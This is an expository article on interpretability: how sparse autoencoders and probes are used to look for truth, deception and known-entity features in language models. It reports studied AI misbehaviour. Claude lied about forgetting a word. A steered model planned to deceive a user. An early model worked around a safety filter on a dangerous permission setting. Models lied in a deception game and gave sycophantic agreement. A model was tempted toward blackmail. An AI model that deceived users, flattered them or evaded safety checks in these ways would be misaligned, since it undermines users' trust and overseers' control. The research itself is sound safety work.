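# Sparse autoencoder features for truth, falsehood and known versus unknown facts in language models

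## What is a dictionary feature, and how are features about truth found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal activity of a language model into separate parts. The language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, and the SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few items from a very large learned set, called a dictionary. Each item is a feature, which has a direction in the space of possible vectors and a strength on each piece of text. Researchers train the SAE on activity recorded from ordinary text, without specifying which features it should learn, and only afterwards examine what the features respond to.

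Most features concern everyday matters such as places, professions or punctuation. A smaller group relates loosely to truth, including features that respond to names the model can or cannot recall facts about, expressions of uncertainty, errors in code, and text about falsehood. Researchers are interested in these because language models hallucinate, meaning that they write fluent text that is false or unsupported by the source they are working from. A feature that tracked this risk could be used to warn of hallucinations or prevent them. But a feature that fires on false statements may respond only to vocabulary common around them, so the evidence that it tracks truth depends largely on how researchers selected and tested it.

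### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector of $n$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

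$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

This running total is the residual stream. After layer $\ell$, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks up to that point have added (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The additive form is convenient for experiments because a researcher can add or subtract a vector and let the later layers run on the result.

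The MLPs are made of neurons, single units that each output one number. The same neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. At most $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in an $n$-dimensional space, but when $n$ is in the thousands, far more can be nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

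Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every underlying feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open dictionaries and found that single neurons closely match a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. The case for looking at directions is stronger in the residual stream, however, because the architecture does not single out individual coordinates there. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

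### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector $x$ into $m$ feature strengths, where $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(x)\, d_j .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j(x)$ is its strength on this token. If a token gives a "basketball" feature a strength of 6, a "surname" feature a strength of 2 and all others zero, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + 6\,d_{\text{basketball}} + 2\,d_{\text{surname}}$. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

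$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j(x).$$

The squared error is smaller when the copy is more accurate. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is smaller when the total feature strength is lower, which in practice drives most strengths to zero. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking every $a_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to match. To prevent this, researchers either hold the directions at unit length or multiply each term of the penalty by the length of $d_j$.

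The penalty also shrinks the values of features that are clearly present. Two common variants avoid this. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a feature's value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and sets it to zero otherwise. Its training usually penalizes the number of active features instead of their values. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

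Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which can contain information for which the dictionary has no feature. Making the dictionary larger does not solve this by itself, since about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

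Training dictionaries is expensive, so many studies use published ones. *Gemma Scope* (2024) supplies them for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a set for Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with separate SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs.

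### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one place. It leaves open how the model computed it. A transcoder addresses that question by approximating an MLP: it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same encoder and decoder formulas as an SAE and change only the target of the loss:

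$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The gain is that effects between features become easy to calculate. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $k$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

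$$a_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_k).$$

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, while the strength $a_i(x)$ measures how much the link matters on a particular input. SAEs provide no such fixed number, because the path between two features runs through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons. Studies disagree about whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but in *Gemma Scope* the transcoders for Gemma 2B damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did at the same sparsity.

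A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths in layer $\ell'$. They train all layers together, adding up the squared errors and a sparsity penalty. A concept that persists through ten layers then needs one feature and not ten, which shortens the chains of cause and effect a researcher must read. Newer designs vary the sparsity rule: *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, pools the features of all layers and keeps the strongest overall, so that some layers may use more than others.

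An 18-layer test model still produced the same next token on half of a set of test prompts when a cross-layer transcoder replaced its MLPs. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's error back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. The graph reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, but the model may have used different steps, and the graph does not show why attention moved information where it did. The team checks the graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects occur.

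### From a feature number to a label

The features in a trained dictionary have no names until someone examines the text that activates them. Researchers called feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, after looking at such text. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly (the top 20, for example) and look for what they share. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

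People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model reads texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and names the concept that distinguishes the two groups. A model then marks whether new texts contain that concept, and the label's score measures how well those marks match the feature's actual strengths.

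Researchers can also label a feature by its effect on the output. Multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores shows, to a first approximation, which tokens the feature promotes. Ameisen and colleagues use the label "say X" for features that mainly promote a particular word. Output effects matter for the study of truth because a feature that fires when a text mentions doubt and a feature that makes the model write "unknown" could easily receive the same name.

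The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make its label seem more accurate than it is. Nearly all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are on text about the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on text about other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges. Templeton and colleagues could measure how often a concept was present when its feature fired, but they had much more difficulty measuring how reliably the feature fired when the concept was present. A feature labeled "false statement" might fire only on false statements and still miss most of them.

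### Searching with labelled examples

To find a feature for a concept, a researcher can start with two sets of prompts, one that contains the concept and a similar one that lacks it, and keep the features that are active only on the first set. The second set rules out many unrelated features, since the strongest features on any single prompt often respond to its punctuation or individual words.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) turned this into two numerical scores in *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of how models treat familiar and unfamiliar names. The separation score counts how often a feature fires at all. For unknown names it is

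$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group on which feature $j$ has a strength above zero. A feature that fires on 90 of 100 unknown names and on 5 of 100 known ones scores $0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$. A perfect detector scores 1, and a feature that ignores the distinction scores 0.

One high score may reflect something peculiar to the sample. Perhaps the unknown names were all of basketball players, and the feature responds to unusual surnames. The remedy is to compute the score separately for several types of entity and keep the lowest. Take two features with these invented scores:

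| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Feature B ranks above Feature A because it works on every type, even though A has the highest single score and the higher average. Ferrando and colleagues also discard any feature that fires on more than 2% of random tokens, which removes those active nearly everywhere.

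The separation score is blind to degree. If a feature fires on every question but twice as strongly before wrong answers, its score is zero. For such cases they use the t-statistic, which compares average strengths:

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{correct}} - \mu_j^{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{correct}})^2}{n^{\text{correct}}} + \dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{error}})^2}{n^{\text{error}}}}} .$$

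Here $\mu$ is the mean strength in each group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose a feature averages 2.0 before correct answers (standard deviation 1.5) and 3.0 before errors (standard deviation 2.0), with 100 examples of each. Then $t = -1.0/\sqrt{0.0225 + 0.04} = -4$. The minus sign means that the feature is stronger before errors. A larger sample moves $t$ further from zero without making the two groups easier to tell apart, so a large value can show that the means differ even when the feature is a poor detector.

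The search covers so many features that some can score well on either measure by chance. If a feature fires at random on half of all names, its separation score has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 100 names in each group, and the best of 16,000 independent features like it would reach nearly 0.3. Researchers therefore choose features on one part of the data and measure them on another. Ferrando and colleagues used half of their entities for the search, a tenth for choosing settings such as thresholds, and the remaining 40% for the test.

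### Changing a feature

A feature can be active on the relevant text without affecting what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues compared features' activity with their effect on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The "California" feature affected the answer but ranked 97th by activity.

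Steering tests for influence by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the force, and a negative value pushes the other way. A related method, clamping, fixes the feature at a chosen strength $c$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the reconstruction error:

$$x \leftarrow x + (c - a_j(x))\, d_j .$$

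If a feature has a strength of 4, clamping it to 40 adds $36\,d_j$. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features to values up to ten times their recorded maximum, in either direction, and usually had to go outside a feature's natural range to see any interesting effect. At a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Steering at these strengths shows what a direction can do to a model, which may differ from what the feature does at its ordinary level. A fair test also needs a control, such as an equally strong push along randomly chosen features, because any large disturbance might change the output.

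Ablation is clamping to zero. It removes only what the feature contributes:

$$x \leftarrow x - a_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Ablation does nothing on a token where the feature is inactive. Because feature directions are not perpendicular, other features may also contribute a component along $d_j$, which ablation leaves in place. A more thorough version removes the activation's entire component along $d_j$, $x \leftarrow x - (\hat{d}_j \cdot x)\,\hat{d}_j$, where $\hat{d}_j$ is $d_j$ scaled to unit length.

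Weight orthogonalization makes that removal permanent by editing the model. For every matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream, it sets

$$W \leftarrow W - \hat{d}_j \hat{d}_j^{\top} W .$$

Afterwards, no block can write along $\hat{d}_j$ on any token or in any layer. If a behaviour disappears, the direction was probably necessary for it. If the behaviour survives, the evidence is weaker, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A successful intervention also does not explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that it may act through several features at once or through a pathway the model does not normally use.

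### Probes and scores

The main alternative to a dictionary is supervised. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit to activations with human-supplied labels. It learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$, and outputs a probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} .$$

When the labels are "true" and "false", $w$ is a truth direction. A simpler recipe needs no fitting. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation on one class minus the average on the other:

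$$v = \mu(x \mid \text{true}) - \mu(x \mid \text{false}) .$$

Dictionary features and difference-of-means vectors can both be used for steering as well as detection. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. The vectors worked as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. However, each vector was built from only one or two positive and negative examples, and Templeton and colleagues expect the vectors to match or outperform the features when more examples are available.

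A sparse probe combines the two approaches by training a supervised classifier on only a few dictionary features, sometimes just one. Peng and colleagues argue that any classifier on SAE features is likely to do worse than one on the raw activations, because the features are an imperfect copy of the activations and cannot contain information the activations lack. This limits the best possible classifier, but a good set of features could still help an ordinary classifier when there are few labelled examples, so experiments are needed to compare the two. If either kind of classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

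These comparisons often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a feature treated as either on or off, AUROC equals $(1 + s)/2$, where $s$ is the separation score, so the feature with a separation score of 0.85 has an AUROC of 0.925.

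F1 judges a detector at one fixed threshold. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of positive cases that raise an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common the positive class is. Take a hallucination detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound answers, and apply it to 1,000 answers:

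| Hallucinations among 1,000 answers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. Because F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinations, it can also make a worthless detector look good. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the answers are hallucinations, and 0.95 when 90% are.

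## Do dictionaries contain features for false or dubious claims?

A feature labelled "falsehood" may respond to talk about falsehood, such as an article that debunks a hoax; to dishonest conduct, where a speaker lies, hides something or poses as someone else; or to a false claim with no sign of falsehood in its wording, such as "The city of Tokyo is in China." Hallucinations mostly resemble the last case, since a model writes an invented fact in much the same prose as a correct one, so a feature for talk about lying would miss them.

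### Telling the meanings apart with minimal pairs

The passages that activate a feature most strongly often don't show whether it responds to false claims or to comments on their falsity, because the two tend to appear together in ordinary text. A minimal pair, which is a true and a false sentence that differ in one word, removes the comments. Marks and Tegmark built such pairs for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of supervised probes, by writing one true and one false statement about which country each city is in. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Without this step, sentences ending in "China" might be mostly true, and a feature that responds to China would look like a feature for truth.

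In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a true sentence and a false one differ by a single word, their feature activations can therefore differ only from that word onward. A feature for false claims should activate more strongly on the false sentence in most pairs, across several subjects.

A feature for unexpected words could also pass this test, because "Tokyo" rarely appears with "China". Testing negated statements rules this out, since "The city of Tokyo is not in China" contains the same unusual pairing but is true. The table shows where ideal features of each type would activate.

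| Text | Talk about falsehood | Dishonest conduct | Unexpected pairing | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | no | no | no | no |
| The city of Tokyo is in China. | no | no | yes | yes |
| The city of Tokyo is not in China. | no | no | yes | no |
| The city of Tokyo is not in Japan. | no | no | no | yes |
| The magazine debunks myths about Tokyo. | yes | no | no | no |
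| An instruction to lie, then "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." | probably | yes | no | no |

The last row is ambiguous because an instruction to lie usually contains words such as "lie" or "deceive". To isolate dishonest behavior, a researcher needs a situation in which the model lies when those words are absent from the context.

### What the 2024 search of Claude 3 Sonnet found

Templeton and colleagues searched their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for features relevant to safety, mostly with small sets of prompts. Their published list includes a short description of each feature, most of them written by Claude. Several features concern discussion of falsehood, including the debunking of myths and misconceptions, conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines, and deepfake videos. Others concern conduct, such as people tricking others, institutions misleading the public, and people lying about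 what they have done. None of the descriptions refers to plain false statements, though a separate feature for errors in code comes closer, since code can contain a bug without being labeled as wrong.

A feature for secrecy fires on passages about black-ops teams, pseudonymous donations and secret court orders. When the researchers clamped it to five times its recorded maximum, Claude wrote in a scratchpad meant for thinking aloud that it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. But much of the text that activates this feature involves no lie, since someone who donates under a pseudonym is being discreet and a secret court order may be entirely accurate.

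In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot do this on request. They found that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. This feature activates most strongly on passages about people who are "torn" or in a "quandary". Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

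These demonstrations on single prompts show that a few directions can push Claude towards a lie or away from one. However, the conflict feature responds to all sorts of dilemmas, and an ordinary factual error involves no dilemma. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the features' existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

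### Deception features in later Claude models

Later reports on Claude models show that a label of this kind can describe a feature only loosely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the technical document released with the model, describes a "fraud/deception" feature. It fires on descriptions of scams, often involving a false identity, and promotes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise". It also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre training, so pretence seems to be enough to activate it, whether or not anyone is misled. In one prompt that did encourage deception, the feature was already active on an earlier, innocent instruction to write professional emails.

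"Fake" can also mean staged. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that responded to a series of emails researchers had designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The feature seems to track the artificial setting, which doesn't determine whether the claims in an email are true.

Anthropic used deception features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview (2026). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts to find the features, then flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. In many flagged transcripts, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction in which a character deceives someone. Anthropic had to remove those groups before reviewing the rest.

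A separate Anthropic analysis of overly aggressive actions by early versions of the same model offers good evidence that some features respond to conduct. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out but added a place where the user could insert it later. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, although the text did not mention concealment or evasion, so vocabulary alone does not explain why they fired. Even so, another Anthropic tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The features tracked the model's getting around a check, which does not require any false statement.

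### Searches in public dictionaries

Researchers outside the AI laboratories have mostly started from the labels that language models wrote for features in public dictionaries. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with deception-related labels fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players conceal which side they are on. The model receives a transcript of earlier rounds, learns that it is the secret leader of one side, and must tell the other players its allegiance, although telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

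In the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of these lies. Only a feature for "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The team then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features from a dictionary made by the company Goodfire. In a variant of the game with snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a Snail whether they turned the features down or up, though the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. The study is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model, but it is direct evidence against choosing a feature as a lie detector by its label.

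DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. Feature strengths differed clearly between responses in which the model made the trade and those in which it refused. However, the features with the largest differences had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These features would probably activate when the model places an order, whether or not the response is dishonest.

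Large groups of features do better when a classifier can learn how to weight them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector built from 1,598 features whose descriptions contain words such as "lie" or "deceit". The researchers took each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over a response and fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples. The detector caught most lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them meant flagging over 10% of honest responses. This result doesn't contradict the silent features in the Secret Agenda game, because the classifier learned from the type of lies it later had to detect and didn't need any single feature to be reliable. The dictionary itself may not have contributed much. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that, on most deception datasets, classifiers on SAE features perform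 the same as or slightly worse than classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B. The main exception is a setting where the model is pressured to do something harmful.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, came closer to a minimal-pair design. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for "True" or "False", with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, the instruction to deceive cut Llama's accuracy from 97% to 10%. To find the features most sensitive to it, they ranked each feature $i$ by

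$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\bar a_i^{\text{deceptive}} - \bar a_i^{\text{truthful}}\,\right| ,$$

where each $\bar a_i$ is the feature's average strength over the whole dataset under one instruction. The top features behaved almost like switches. One in layer 16 of Llama was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 almost only under the deceptive one.

This ranking cannot find a feature for false claims, because each average mixes true statements with false ones. A feature that fired on every false statement and no true one, whatever the instruction, would have $\Delta_i = 0$. The features it does find may track an intention to deceive, but they could equally be responding to words in the instruction, such as "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Long and colleagues did not test whether changing any features would change the answers.

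### The Hypocrisy Gap

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) starts from labelled claims. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and tries to detect cases in which the model "knows" better.

For each question, the researchers write two neutral prompts, one proposing the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong answer. Both prompts ask whether the claim is correct and request a Yes or No. The researchers record the SAE feature strengths $z$ on the last token before the reply and rescale each feature to a common range to get $\tilde z$. They then fit a linear probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Finally, they scale the probe's weight vector $w$ to unit length to get $v = w / \lVert w \rVert_2$, a truth direction in the space of features.

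The same question then comes from a user who confidently gives the wrong answer. The model explains its view in a few sentences and ends with a verdict on whether the user is correct. Averaging the features over everything it writes gives $z_{\text{expl}}$, while $z_{\text{true}}$ comes from the neutral prompt with the correct answer. The two scores and the gap are

$$T = v \cdot \tilde z_{\text{true}}, \qquad F = v \cdot \tilde z_{\text{expl}}, \qquad H = T - F,$$

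with $T$ and $F$ each standardised across the test examples before the subtraction. If $T$ is 1.2 and $F$ is −0.8, then $H$ is 2.0. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model endorsed the truth when asked neutrally and departed from it under pressure.

Shiromani and colleagues compare $H$ with a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities. The baseline measures how much more likely the model is to give the verdict "correct" than "incorrect" before it writes its explanation. The table gives the AUROC for detecting sycophantic answers. It also gives the AUROC for each half of the gap alone, with the sign of $F$ reversed because a low $F$ is meant to indicate sycophancy.

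| Model | $H$ | $T$ alone | $-F$ alone | Output baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.763 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.639 | 0.499 |

The gap beats the baseline on all three models, but on Qwen its 5–95% interval runs from 0.486 to 0.614, which includes chance performance. The explanation score alone does better than the gap on Gemma and Llama, so subtracting it from the supposed internal belief made detection worse. However, the explanation score has an unfair advantage because it averages over all the generated text, including the final line with the verdict that the detector has to predict.

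Results are similar when the researchers keep only the cases where the classifier judges that the model knows the truth, with scores of 0.739 on Gemma, 0.550 on Qwen and 0.558 on Llama. They also fine-tuned existing SAEs on part of the benchmark and reached 0.964 on Gemma 7B and 0.943 on Mistral 7B, against baselines of 0.693 and 0.730. The fine-tuned dictionaries are no longer evidence about what unsupervised training finds. The paper describes the fine-tuning as aligning the features for the neutral judgement and the pressured explanation, but its formula minimises their inner product, which would tend to make them less aligned. SAEs trained from scratch on the task scored only 0.526 to 0.530 on the same questions.

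Shiromani and colleagues do not report how many non-zero weights the classifier has or how accurate it is on the neutral prompts. An L1 penalty can leave a handful of features or several hundred, so the study cannot show that one feature, or even a small group, captures the distinction.

It is also unclear whether the classifier detects truth or only the model's upcoming answer. In the neutral prompts, the correct answer is Yes for a true claim and No for a false one, and the recording comes from the token just before the model replies. If the model usually answers correctly, a direction that only predicts "Yes" would fit the labels almost as well. Sycophantic explanations provide weak evidence against this reading. They end by agreeing with the user, so a direction for agreement should score them higher, yet they scored lower on all three models. The evidence is weak because a direction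 that predicts a one-word reply may behave quite differently when averaged over several sentences. A better check would be to ask "Is this claim factually incorrect?" in half of the prompts, so that the correct answer for true claims is No. The instruction to deceive in Long and colleagues' study could serve the same purpose, because it reverses the answer without changing whether the statement is true.

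None of these studies presents a single feature that separates true from false sentences in minimal pairs and still does so when the sentences are negated. One may exist, though. Most of the searches began with labels or with prompts about lying, which favour features for discussion of lying and for dishonest behaviour. Templeton and colleagues also thought that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than even their dictionary of 34 million contained.

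## How does a model mark names it knows and names it does not?

Searches that start from a model's own right and wrong answers have found clearer features than searches for lies have, but these features respond to names rather than statements. Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity features, which fire mainly on names the model can recall facts about, and unknown-entity features, which fire mainly on names it cannot recall facts about. An entity is any named thing, such as a person, film or city. Both kinds of feature fire on the name itself, before the model answers, so they cannot indicate whether the answer is true. They are relevant to hallucination because a model may invent a birthplace for an athlete it has no information about.

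### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The names come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain.

| Type | Names | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

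For each name, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model to complete statements about the attributes and compared its answers with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer.

The labels therefore describe one model's recall, and the same film can be known to a large model and unknown to a small one. They are also rough, as the researchers acknowledge. A model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, and it may know things about a player that the three questions leave out. The threshold varies too, since a player needs two right answers out of three to count as known and a film needs only two out of six. Dropping names with one right answer separates the groups more cleanly, but the scores then cover only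 clear cases.

Ferrando and colleagues then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. In "LeBron James", only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole name. They confirmed that early attention heads in Gemma 2 2B and 9B bring the parts of a name together there.

However, the vector at a name's last token does not always hold the complete name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a name from that vector alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. When Phi-2 could also see the original sentence, its score rose from 64% to 93%. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

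### Features that work across players, films, cities and songs

Ferrando and colleagues then calculated the separation score of every feature in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The features that work on all four types of name are also concentrated in the middle layers. Features in the early layers are weaker and tend to work on only one type.

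They searched all layers and chose the known-entity feature and the unknown-entity feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. Their 2% filter, which used random tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, guards against features that respond to something broader than names, such as rare words. The two chosen features in Gemma 2 2B fire on only 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens in a different collection of web text.

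These pairs show how the two features behave:

| Known-entity feature fires | Unknown-entity feature fires |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

Unlike the misspelled "Joordan", "20 Angry Men" consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order. Both film titles end in the same word, so the difference must come from earlier in the title. Ferrando and colleagues also ran the features on sentences about companies, apps, monuments, scientific theories and made-up things such as "Quixium alloy". They present the results as a sign that the features extend beyond the four types in the search, but they give no firing rates for these sentences.

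They do give rates for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not know. They tested Gemma 2 2B and the two models on which they repeated the search, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Firing rate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, and this test does not depend on the rough labels. But the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. Some of the new songs may have titles that are common phrases or that match an older song's, which could explain some of the misses. The test also has no comparison set of older, famous songs, so it cannot show how often the unknown-entity feature fires by mistake.

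As in Gemma 2 2B, the most general features in the two larger models are in the middle layers, even though a different team made the dictionaries for Llama. All of these features come from base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, yet steering with them can change how often the chat versions decline to answer.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which aims to make a model forget chosen information, reuses this method to look for the same two kinds of feature, but fills the unknown group with synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". This is quicker than testing the model on thousands of names, but it separates names by whether they belong to anyone famous rather than by whether the model can recall facts about them.

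### A direction for questions about invented things

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) also used real and invented names, but no SAE, in *Where Confabulation Lives*. They studied confabulation, their term for making up facts about unknown entities. They wrote about 1,500 questions in eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Each category mixes real entities, such as insulin, with invented ones, such as "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". They recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct in layer 14, at the last token before the answer.

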